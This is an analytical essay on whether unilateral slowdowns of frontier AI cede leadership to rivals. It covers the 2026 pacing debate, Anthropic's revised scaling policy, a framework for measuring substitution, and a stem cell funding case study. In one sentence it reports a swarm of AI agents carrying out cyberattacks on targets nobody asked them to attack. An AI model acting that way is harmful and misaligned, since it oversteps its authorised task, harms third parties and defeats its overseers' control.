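# Does Unilateral Restraint Hand AI Leadership to Rivals? Testing the Claim Against Past Cases

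## The argument that restraint hands AI leadership to rivals

Unilateral restraint means that a country or company limits its own work on a technology, or its sales of it, without a matching promise from its rivals. In artificial intelligence, the debate over restraint mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models. Many researchers and some heads of those companies want development to slow down. They fear that developers could lose control of their systems, or that criminals could use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons. A common objection is that whoever slows down alone merely passes the lead to a rival.

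Proposals to slow AI development are meant to gain time, but they differ in degree. A pause stops frontier development for a time, while pacing runs it below full speed so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks extra time would be more useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he estimated that even an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

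### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. One party slows its frontier development, and its rivals make no promise to do the same.
2. A rival does the work that the slower party gives up.
3. The rival thereby gains the lead.
4. The rival's lead would be worse than the slower party's, for safety or for freedom.
5. So the party should not slow alone.

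Premise 2, the substitution premise, is plausible for AI because the basic methods are public and the economic and military rewards are large. But this causal claim can fail. A rival already working as fast as its money and chips allow has no spare capacity to take over someone else's work, so the work goes undone. Substitution can also be partial. The substitution ratio measures its degree by dividing the rival's extra output by the output the restrained party gave up.

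Premises 2 and 3 can each be true without the other, though people often conflate them. A rival might do half of the work the leader forgoes and still be behind. It might also take the lead without any substitution, by continuing at its old speed while the leader pauses. Suppose one developer is twelve months ahead of another and both move at the same speed. If the leader pauses for three months, its lead shrinks to nine months even though the rival has not sped up. If the leader pauses for fifteen months, the rival ends up three months ahead. A defender of the argument can therefore give up premise 2 and still reach the conclusion if the pause is long enough. Substitution matters a great deal for a short pause, because a rival would have to speed up to overtake in time.

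Premise 4 is part forecast and part value judgement. The conclusion also depends on whether the harm of the rival's lead would outweigh the safety gained by slowing down, a comparison the list leaves out. Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims, and the cases in the following sections bear mainly on them. In these cases, governments and companies held back from other technologies, including stem cell research and the export of encryption.

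### Countries and companies

People make this argument about both countries and companies. In the country version, the party that slows is nearly always the United States and the rival is China, and defenders of the argument fear that an authoritarian government will control the strongest AI. In the company version, the rival is any other developer, including one in the same city, and they fear that a careless developer will control it.

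Evidence for one version of the argument may not support the other. When a single company stops, its domestic competitors can hire its staff, win its customers and rent its unused computing power. All of this can happen without changing the country's position, so proof that American companies readily replace one another would be little evidence that China would replace America. In a national pause, every company in the country stops together and the work can continue only abroad, where developers may have fewer chips or less capital. Evidence that foreign developers could not fill the gap would reassure a government, but it would be of almost no use to a company deciding whether to pause while its domestic competitors continue.

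The remedies also differ. A government can bind all the companies in its country with one law, but to bind another country it needs an agreement whose terms each side can verify.

### The country version in the debate of 2026

The current round of the debate began in September 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Four days later, Amodei published his essay on pacing. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

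Amodei proposed three steps, and wrote that they did not amount to halting the training of models:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
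- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX later endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

Critics answered with the race argument within days. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with President Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" and described two ways of winning. One is to supply the open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) that everybody else builds on. The other is to reach superintelligence first. Leavy thinks the plan endangers both. Leavy's main evidence is that China already leads in open-weight models, with users downloading one Chinese family, Qwen, three billion times in six months. That figure shows that China has the means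 to fill a gap left by American companies, but because China built this lead while those companies were working at full speed, it does not show that rivals gain when they hold back.

Some critics did not rely on the race argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the industry should not police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial contest at the time. In China, the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The text gave a basis for this suspicion, since Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. This is denial, the withholding of a product from a rival, which differs from limiting one's own development. Amodei's plan combines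 the two because a country whose rival is short of chips can slow down and still stay ahead.

In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He then proposed American legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

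Amodei gave his clearest statement of the country version in a post on X on 6 December 2026. He wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he put the chances of China joining at "very low" and added that "we should try". He thought it more realistic that democracies would introduce controls, including export measures that constrain China, while China limited its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party.

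China's foreign ministry replied two days later by calling for a global governance framework based on broad consensus. In the remarks quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026), spokeswoman Mao Ning neither accepted nor refused a pause. According to the same article, Trump has rejected calls for a pause, arguing that restrictions would give China an edge.

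Amodei and Trump thus use the same argument but differ on which kinds of restraint it applies to. Amodei applies it to an American pause but not to American pacing. His position is consistent if two empirical conditions hold: pacing delays the United States by less than its lead over China, and export controls keep China from catching up in the meantime.

### The company version and Anthropic's change of policy

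Anthropic once committed to pausing AI development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks introduced in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaced its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment the same way. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still presented it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

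Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which the risk to society depends on what all developers do and one company controls only its own part. It argues that if a single developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moves, and the careful ones would lose the ability to study safety. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

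This reasoning rests on premises 3 and 4. It requires competitors only to continue, not to speed up, so a finding that substitution is small would not refute it. It is also a forecast, as Anthropic acknowledged in the same passage that the situation "has not yet arisen", and it cited no case in which a less careful developer had overtaken one that paused.

Competition was not the only reason. In the announcement that accompanied the new policy, Anthropic (2026) listed three difficulties:

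- The capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that it was high either.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- A company could hardly meet the requirements for more advanced models by itself. The strictest security standard of the research organisation RAND, for example, probably requires help from national security agencies.

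The last point concerns what a company can do alone, not who overtakes it. But Anthropic was clearly thinking about rivals too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until its own measures are at least as good. By making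 the first promise, Anthropic concedes to advocates of restraint that a developer far enough ahead can stop for a while without handing the lead to anyone.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. People also dispute whether the old promise was ever unconditional. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new version, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Karnofsky replied that his own earlier writing on such commitments had discussed "escape clauses" for when a less scrupulous rival came close to pulling ahead. Anthropic has revised the policy three times since February, most recently in May 2026.

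### Mutual and unilateral pauses

Most prominent supporters of a pause do not ask for a unilateral one. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter keeps proposing a treaty with China and an opponent keeps answering that America must not pause alone. The post quotes three advocates. The campaign group PauseAI is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", and wants China to sign. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky does not want any one country to "unilaterally cease AI research"; he wants major powers to declare themselves willing to stop, in large enough numbers that none of them loses by agreeing. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests, sets out a sequence in which company leaders first agree to a conditional pause, the United States and China then do the same, and an international pause follows.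 Three quotations may not represent all supporters, but these come from the largest activist group in the field and two of its best-known speakers.

Premise 1 is false of a mutual pause, so the argument does not reach it. It does reach several other proposals:

| Proposal | Who remains unbound | Version that applies |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses, as Anthropic's policy required before February 2026 | All other developers | Company |
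| American or democratic companies slow together, as in the second step of Amodei's plan | Chinese developers | Country |
| The United States pauses by itself | Chinese developers | Country |
| The United States and China pause together and verify it | Developers in countries outside the agreement | Neither, as long as both comply and outsiders are far behind |

When companies slow down together, their restraint is mutual among themselves but still unilateral towards China. A common rule therefore removes the fear of losing out to a domestic competitor, but the concern that the country will lose out to China remains. This is why Amodei combines a joint slowdown with export controls.

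One objection to a mutual pause is that China might refuse, and another is that it might sign and then cheat. The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* grants both possibilities. These objections concern negotiation and verification, so evidence on whether rivals take over abandoned work does not settle them. But if China did refuse, the United States could only slow down without China or not slow down at all, and the race argument would then apply in full.

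## How to turn the claim into a test

Past cases can count for or against premises 2 and 3, but only once the claim is exact. The bare statement that a rival will do the work instead leaves open which rival, which work, how much of it, and what the rival would have done anyway. A test settles these points in the following order:

1. Name the restrained party, the exact activity it limited and the dates.
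2. Name the rival that supposedly gained.
3. Choose the measure of leadership.
4. Estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the restraint, from a comparison group.
5. Compute the substitution ratio.
6. Look for relocation, in which the restrained party's own people or firms carry on the work in another place or with other money.
7. Check whether the effect lasted.

An analyst should choose the measure of leadership before looking at the results. Leadership in most technologies can be measured in a dozen ways, and a rival will usually have gained on at least one of them.

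### Parties, activity and dates

The activity needs an exact description because restraints often limit less than people assume. A government that stops funding a line of research has not banned it, and private donors may fund it instead. A company that declines to sell a product may keep developing it. In such cases, counting the full headline amount as the loss will make the ratio wrong.

The rival has to be a particular country or company, and it has to fit the version of the argument under test.

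The start date matters because people can react to a restraint before it takes effect. Scientists may leave, and firms may move their orders, while a legislature is still debating a ban. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, sets out how to measure a policy's effects when they cross borders. The method formally assumes, among other things, that nobody adjusts in advance. If people do adjust, the "before" figures already contain part of the effect, and the comparison understates it. The safest start date is therefore the day people could first see the restraint coming, which may be well before it became law.

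### Three meanings of leadership

Leadership can mean the largest share of output, the most advanced capability, or the time by which one party is ahead. In AI, different countries lead on different measures. The research group Epoch AI ranks models on an index of capabilities, and every model at the top of it between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. China leads by share of output, at least among models that anyone can download. Hugging Face (2026), a platform that hosts such models, reported that Chinese ones accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year, more than American ones. China also leads in AI publications, citations and patent grants, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Writers can therefore find figures to support either the claim that America is ahead or the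 claim that it has already lost.

Measuring a lead in capability or in time normally gives the same ranking, but the size of the lead can differ. If progress speeds up, a rival that stays seven months behind falls further behind in capability.

Restraint also affects the measures differently. A company that stops making its older products loses market share but keeps its most advanced capability. One that pauses training its next model can keep its customers for a while but starts losing lead time immediately. People who fear that a rival will reach superintelligence first worry about capability and time, so a past case in which the restrained party lost only market share only weakly supports their fear. Such a case bears more directly on Leavy's other concern, about who supplies the models that everyone else builds on.

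### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Rivals in a promising technology tend to grow whether or not anyone holds back. Nobody can observe how much they would have grown without the restraint, so analysts estimate it using a similar field or country that the restraint did not affect. For example, they can compare the rival country's growth in the restricted field with its growth in a neighbouring field that the leader left unrestricted. If the restricted field grew by 12% and the neighbouring one by 8%, the restraint would account for about 4 percentage points of growth. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate, and it is reliable only if the two fields would otherwise have grown at similar rates.

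Comparing the leader directly with the rival does not work because, as Butts shows, using a comparison group that the policy also affects biases the estimate. Suppose a restraint cuts the leader's output by 20 units and 2 of those units move to the rival. The difference between their outputs changes by 22 units, so an analyst who uses the rival as the comparison group will overstate the leader's loss by the 2 units that moved.

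Butts's examples include the American Empowerment Zones, poor districts where the federal government gave businesses incentives to locate. One team of economists compared the zones with mostly distant districts that had qualified but were not chosen, and found a significant fall in poverty. Another team compared them with districts within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Benefits that spilled over the boundary would explain the disagreement, because they would have helped the nearby districts too.

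*Treatment Geometry and Causal Identification with Earth Observation Data* (2026) recommends comparison units that the policy plausibly did not reach through the causal pathway in question but that resemble the affected units in other ways. The most distant comparison is therefore not necessarily the best. The two requirements are hard to meet together, because the companies most similar to a developer that pauses are its closest competitors, which are also the first to gain from the pause. In technology, the pathway runs through staff, customers, suppliers and funding, so a good comparison field shares few of these with the restricted one.

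### The substitution ratio

Both parts of the ratio, the rival's extra output and the output the restrained party gave up, are differences from the counterfactual:

**Substitution ratio = (rival's actual output − rival's output without the restraint) ÷ (leader's output without the restraint − leader's actual output)**

At a ratio of 1 the rival makes up everything the leader gave up, and at 0 it makes up nothing.

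In a hypothetical case, a leader makes 60 units a year and a rival makes 40. The leader, which would otherwise have stayed at 60, cuts 20. The rival rises to 45, but the comparison group suggests that it would have reached 43 anyway. Only 2 of the rival's 5 extra units are due to the restraint, so the ratio is 2/20, or 0.1. Crediting the restraint with all 5 would give 0.25.

In this example, nine-tenths of the abandoned work went undone, yet the leader's share of total output fell from 60% to 47% (40 of 85 units), and the rival moved into first place. Substitution caused almost none of this change. Without the 2 units the rival picked up, the leader would still have fallen to 48% (40 of 83 units) and lost first place.

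A simple rule covers every case of this kind. The rival overtakes the leader in output when

**cut × (1 + substitution ratio) > the gap there would have been without the restraint.**

Here the gap would have been 60 − 43 = 17 units, which is less than 20 × 1.1 = 22. Any cut of more than 17 units would have lost the leader first place even with no substitution. Full substitution, a ratio of 1, would have lowered that limit to 8.5. So if the ratio is between 0 and 1, substitution can at most halve the cut a leader can make without losing first place, and the size of the cut relative to the lead matters a great deal.

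A high ratio can also leave the lead intact. Suppose the leader makes 80 units and the rival 20, and neither would otherwise have grown. The leader stops making 10 units of an older product, and the rival takes over 9 of them, so the ratio is 0.9. The leader's share falls from 80% to 71% (70 of 99 units), but the leader is still far in front, and its newest product is as many months ahead as before. The rival replaced nearly all the abandoned work, but leadership did not change hands on any of the three measures.

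The ratio can also be negative, if the rival's work depends on the leader's. *America First*, a newsletter essay, describes a simplified view of AI in which American companies advance the frontier and Chinese ones follow by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese progress depends on American models, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the rival's "extra" output would be negative. The essay offers this as a possibility and does not measure it.

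### Carbon leakage, a measure of the same form

Climate economists have long used such a ratio. When one country makes emissions expensive, its factories may lose business to countries without such rules. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries taking action, divided by the reduction inside them. The substitution ratio is the same calculation with output in place of emissions.

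Estimates of leakage vary widely. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed research on schemes that make companies hold tradable permits for their emissions. Across 25 modelling studies, the leakage rate ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Negative values are possible because climate policy can also spread cleaner technology abroad.

Those are model results. In studies of what happened after the schemes began, Chen and colleagues found no significant effect on international trade, but they found that companies shifted investment to places outside the schemes. The trade result needs some caution because most of the studies cover years when the European Union protected vulnerable industries with free permits. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, measured leakage in manufacturing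 across 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median rate was about 3%, but the average was 14% because small open economies and industries such as basic metals had much higher rates.

If restraint in technology behaves similarly, little work will move in most cases and a lot will move in a few, so the average will be a poor guide to any one case. Leakage also depends heavily on who else joins. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10% of the world's emissions lowered the leakage rate by nearly 5 percentage points. In one model they cite, the European Union's leakage through lost competitiveness was 28% if it acted without China and 3% if China took part.

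The analogy applies only to premise 2. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and nobody gains a strategic lead by emitting it, so leakage rates are not evidence about whether a rival overtakes.

### Relocation and lasting effects

Sometimes the same people continue the work. Scientists who lose public money find private donors, and companies move a project to a foreign subsidiary. The effect on the result depends on where the work goes.

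In the earlier example, suppose that 8 of the 20 units the leader cut reappear at home in privately funded laboratories that the official count leaves out. The real cut is then 12 units, and the ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.17. But the leader then has 48 of 93 units, or 52%, so it never lost first place and only appeared to because the count was incomplete.

Whether work that moves abroad supports the claim depends on which version of the claim is being tested. Suppose the rival country's 2 extra units come from the leader's own subsidiary there. No rival company has gained, but a foreign government now has jurisdiction over the work, and the staff may take their skills to local employers. It is best to count such output separately. How readily firms relocate also seems to vary by country. According to Chen and colleagues, companies under China's pilot emissions schemes moved emissions to unregulated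 sister firms, while a study of multinationals in the European scheme found no significant shift.

The last step is to check how long the effect lasted. A rival that leads for a year and then falls back has gained much less than the race argument predicts. But losses can compound, because sales pay for the research that produces the next generation of products. BCG's *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (2020) warned of such a downward spiral for American chipmakers. With only a year or two of data, an analyst cannot tell a temporary dip from the start of a spiral, and may miss new laboratories and factories, which take years to open. The analyst therefore needs figures from before the restraint, during it and several years after it began, plus some from after its end if it has ended.

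### Common errors

One mistake is to credit the restraint with growth that was already under way. If the rival's output was climbing at the same rate before the restraint began, or climbed just as fast in fields the restraint did not touch, then the restraint explains little. For example, if American companies slowed down next year and downloads of Chinese models such as Qwen kept rising, someone who only compared downloads before and after would blame the slowdown for a trend that started earlier.

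**Treating denial as self-restraint.** Denial takes away something the rival used to buy, which can slow it at first but also gives it a strong reason to make its own. Under self-restraint the rival loses no supplier, so the question is whether it takes up work that another country has dropped. If Chinese firms build chips because they can no longer buy American ones, this is evidence that a customer can replace a supplier, but much weaker evidence that China would take over research that America had stopped.

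An analyst can tell the two apart by checking whether the restrained party made less or only sold less to certain buyers. Some policies do both, since lost sales can shrink the research budget, and then the analyst has to estimate each effect separately.

**Relying on forecasts by affected industries.** Companies that face a restriction know their market well, but they also have a reason to predict severe harm. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, commissioned the BCG study, as BCG discloses in its summary, *Restricting Trade with China Could End United States Semiconductor Leadership*. The study put the American share of world chip sales at 48% in 2018. It forecast that the share could fall to 40% within three to five years if the existing restrictions on sales to China stayed in place, and to 30% under a complete ban. It also forecast that South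 Korea would probably overtake the United States within a few years if the restrictions escalated.

The American share instead rose to 53.4% in 2025, the highest since 1984, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* by LaRocca (2026), the same association's director of market research. American chipmakers also spent a record $76.8 billion on research and development that year, so there is no sign of the spiral either. Still, this does not prove that the restrictions were harmless. Washington changed them several times after the forecast, and the AI boom greatly increased demand for the chips that American companies design. Their share might have been even higher without the restrictions.

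It is unclear how far to discount such forecasts in general. The Pew Charitable Trusts review *Government Regulation Costs Lower, Benefits Greater Than Industry Estimates* (2015) concluded that past regulations had cost less than industry predicted. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 comparisons between forecasts and outcomes and found only a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. An industry forecast is therefore useful as a hypothesis, but it cannot replace evidence of what happened. The same is true of evidence that foreign firms could supply a product, which is the subject of the foreign availability test in export law, because a firm that could fill a gap may never do so.

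**Selecting only cases that drew protest will tend to exaggerate substitution.** A restraint that costs an industry money leads to hearings, lobbying and commissioned studies, while one that costs little because no rival responded leaves few records. Stem cells, encryption and chips all became famous partly because scientists or companies complained, which is a good reason to compare them with biological weapons, where no industry stood to lose sales.

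Maas (2022), in *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, describes a related bias. People remember dangerous new weapons and failed arms control, but pay little attention to technologies that nobody built. Maas's examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. But adding every abandoned technology to the list would create the opposite bias. Maas acknowledges that some of these projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive, and a rival's lack of interest in such projects is not evidence against substitution. A fair test needs cases in which a capable rival had good reason to pursue the work.

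### What would confirm or refute the premise

The cut-offs are partly arbitrary, but fixing them in advance stops anyone from adjusting them to fit the results. In a given case, a ratio of 0.5 or more confirms the substitution premise, provided that the rival's extra output appeared after the restraint and mainly in the restricted activity. A ratio below 0.2 refutes it, provided that the rival had the means and the motive to do the work. Anything in between is partial substitution. If the records are too poor to estimate a ratio, as they may be for a secret programme, the case stays open rather than counting as a ratio of zero.

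The loss of leadership needs its own test. It counts as an effect of the restraint only if the rival pulled ahead on the measure chosen at the start, stayed ahead, and would not have done so otherwise. The two tests can come out in four ways:

| | Rival takes a lasting lead because of the restraint | Leader stays ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **High ratio** | Premises 2 and 3 both hold | The rival does the work but does not gain the lead |
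| **Low ratio** | The leader's own cut costs it the lead, and most of the work goes undone | Premises 2 and 3 both fail |

If a case combines a low ratio with a lost lead, defenders of the race argument have to concede that restraint reduced the total amount of dangerous work, and advocates of restraint have to concede that it made the leader lose its position.

A single case can refute only the extreme claims that rivals always fill the gap (if its ratio is low) or never do (if its ratio is high). The claim that matters for policy is that rivals usually fill the gap when they have the means and the motive. That claim is confirmed if the ratio is high in most such cases and refuted if it is low in most of them.

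## Stem cells: measuring a funding limit against what would have happened

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into almost any type of cell in the body. Scientists use them to study early development and hope they will one day replace tissue lost to diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated the cells in 1998, from five-day-old embryos produced by in vitro fertilisation. The cells can keep dividing in a laboratory for months or years as a "line", which other laboratories can share. Making a line destroys the embryo, so many people who oppose abortion also oppose the research.

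From 2001 to 2009, the US government limited its funding of embryonic stem cell research while countries such as the United Kingdom, Israel and Singapore supported theirs. Several teams have since measured what happened, which makes the case a good test of the claim that a country that restrains itself hands leadership to rival countries.

### What the policy limited

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on existing stem cell lines, but not on lines made later. He said there were more than 60 existing lines and that taxpayers should not encourage "further destruction of human embryos" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2001). The registry kept by the NIH, the government's medical research agency, originally listed 78 lines, but many turned out to be unavailable or unsuitable, leaving researchers with 21, according to the Congressional Research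 Service's *Stem Cell Research*. President Barack Obama revoked the limit on 9 March 2009.

The policy banned no research. Companies, charities and state governments could still pay for work on new lines, but a laboratory that also held federal grants had to keep that work physically separate from its federally funded work, and some groups had to build duplicate facilities. Few academic scientists could ignore the limit, because federal money paid for 63% of the country's academic research and development (Levine, 2008, *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries*).

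How much funding the policy took away depends on the baseline. No federal money had gone to human embryonic stem cells before 2001, so the policy expanded funding compared with the past. Since 1996, Congress had also barred federal funding of any research that destroys embryos, so neither Bill Clinton nor Obama could have funded the creation of new lines. The fairest baseline is the plan the Clinton administration published in August 2000. Under that plan, the NIH would have funded work on lines that others had made with private money, regardless of when the lines were made. The Bush administration put the plan on hold in April 2001. Scientists could anticipate restrictions even earlier, after the disputed presidential election of late 2000, so any effect could have begun well before August 2001.

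### The early alarm

In April 2004, more than 200 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Bush that leadership in stem cell research had shifted to the United Kingdom. In June, 58 senators named Singapore, South Korea and Australia as well.

Two years later, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, published figures that seemed to support them. They found 132 papers, published up to the end of 2004, that reported using or making the cells, and concluded that the United States was "falling behind in the international race". The yearly counts appear in *Stem Cell Spin* (2006), a rebuttal in The New Atlantis, a magazine that defended the policy. American groups wrote 3 of 10 papers in 2002 and 20 of 77 in 2004, so their share fell from 30% to 26% while their output rose almost sevenfold.

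These counts cannot show the policy's effect, because Owen-Smith and McCormick did not compare stem cells with any other field. They also counted papers by international teams separately, so the American quarter excludes papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues. With so few papers, the counting method greatly affects the result. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, assigned each paper to the country of its corresponding author and credited the United States with 41 papers in 2004, or 42% of the world total. The New Atlantis overstated the American share when it reported that Americans had written 46% of the 132 papers, because 46% was their share of the institutions involved.

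### A shortfall measured against another field

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, supplied a comparison field. They used the difference-in-differences method, which in this case had four steps:

1. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells from a report that the NIH had published in June 2001, before the policy.
2. For comparison, they took 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a technique for switching genes off.
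3. For each year up to 2007, they counted the later papers that cited either group, separately for American and foreign authors.
4. They worked out how American output had changed relative to foreign output in each field, and compared the two changes.

Comparing Americans with foreigners removes the effect of anything that changed stem cell research everywhere, and comparing stem cells with RNA interference does the same for anything that changed American biology in general, such as the gradual spread of science to other countries. As an invented example, suppose Americans once wrote 100 papers for every 100 foreign ones in both fields, and now write 90 per 100 on RNA interference and 54 per 100 on stem cells. The expected figure for stem cells is then 90, and the actual figure is 40% lower.

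RNA interference is a reasonable match because American scientists pioneered both fields in 1998 and the methods differ so much that a laboratory could not easily switch between them. From 2002 to 2007, American stem cell output averaged 41% below the expected level (the paper's summary gives 35–40%). The gap narrowed from 59% in 2002 and 2003 to 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

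Two details weaken the link between the shortfall and the policy. The shortfall was already 51% in 2001, although many of that year's papers must have come from projects that began before August. Furman and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty after the election, and accept that uncertainty may have discouraged researchers more than the policy did. They also found an American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003 when they used other stem cell research, on adult or animal cells, as the comparison field. They distrust this comparison because scientists could switch from human embryos to mouse embryos. But switching would have raised American output in the comparison field and made the shortfall look larger. It looked smaller instead, which suggests that something was holding back American stem cell research in general.

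The 41% is relative to foreign output, so it grows when foreigners speed up as well as when Americans slow down. It does not mean that Americans wrote 41% fewer papers than they otherwise would have. Calculating the substitution ratio requires measuring the two changes separately. One result suggests that the foreign response was small. After allowing for the American shortfall, citations to the founding stem cell papers grew about as fast as citations to the RNA interference papers, with no statistically significant difference. If foreign laboratories had taken over most of the missing work, the stem cell citations should have grown faster. However, with only 16 founding papers, the test could miss a moderate increase.

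### A second count finds no shortfall

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted papers on human embryonic stem cells instead of citations to the field's founding works. They found 1,847 from 1999 to 2010 and credited each one to every country with an author on it. They compared each country's share with its share in two unrestricted fields, and sorted other countries into those with flexible rules and those whose laws or customs constrained the research.

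| Share of papers, to 2010 | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

If the policy had held Americans back, their share should have been lower in the first column than in the other two. It was as high or higher, even when other stem cell papers are counted from 1980, which raises the American share of those papers to 31%. The United Kingdom came second in human embryonic stem cell research, with 8%. Vakili and colleagues conclude that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research.

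### Why the studies differ

Researchers disagree more about what American scientists would have produced without the policy than about what they did produce. Levine, who also counted citations to founding papers, put the American share of stem cell work up to 2006 at 36%, close to the 34% that Vakili and colleagues found. But he put the American share at 47% for RNA interference and 46% for a broader sample of biology. By his measure, the United States underperformed in stem cell work more than any other country.

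The American share of RNA interference papers, the benchmark for stem cell research, was itself falling. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, put it at 47% in 1998–2001, 39% in 2002–2005 and 34% in 2006–2008, as other countries took up the technique. Using a count that runs to 2010, when both fields were much larger, therefore gives American stem cell research a lower benchmark than using one that stops in 2006.

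The totals are also a poor measure of the early years. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years after the discovery, about 2% of the 1,847 that Vakili and colleagues counted, so even a severe slump in 2002 and 2003 would barely change that total. The studies don't cover quite the same research either, because many papers that cite the founding works report no experiments on the cells.

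Both main studies found that the United States lagged at first and then recovered, and that Americans turned to foreign partners. The United States remained the largest single producer throughout, and its papers had more influence. Löser and colleagues found that other scientists cited American stem cell papers from 2007 to 2010 an average of 12.6 times a year, against 9.5 for the whole field. Premise 3, that the rival gains the lead, therefore fails. The substitution premise remains open because none of these studies yields a reliable ratio. If Vakili and colleagues are right, Americans gave up so little that rivals had hardly anything to take over.

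Making new lines was an exception. Moon and Cho sorted 993 papers by subject and found that Americans had contributed to 14% of papers on making lines in 2002–2005, compared with 30% of stem cell papers overall. China, South Korea and the United Kingdom all increased their shares of the work on making lines over the same period. In 2006–2008 the American share recovered to 27%, and the shares of those three countries fell somewhat.

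These shares rest on very few papers (the 14% is 5 of 36), and a rival's share can rise without it publishing more. The policy probably worked indirectly here. Even without it, the federal government would not have paid to make new stem cell lines, but the policy made new lines less useful to American scientists by barring their use in federally funded work.

### Who filled the gap

Americans did much of the replacement work in the United States with non-federal money, and the richest institutions managed this best. Furman and colleagues found an average shortfall of about 33% at the 25 leading American universities and 46% at other American institutions. The leading universities had almost fully recovered by 2004, while the others never quite did. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Federal spending on the approved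 lines also grew, from about $24 million in 2005 to $88 million in 2008.

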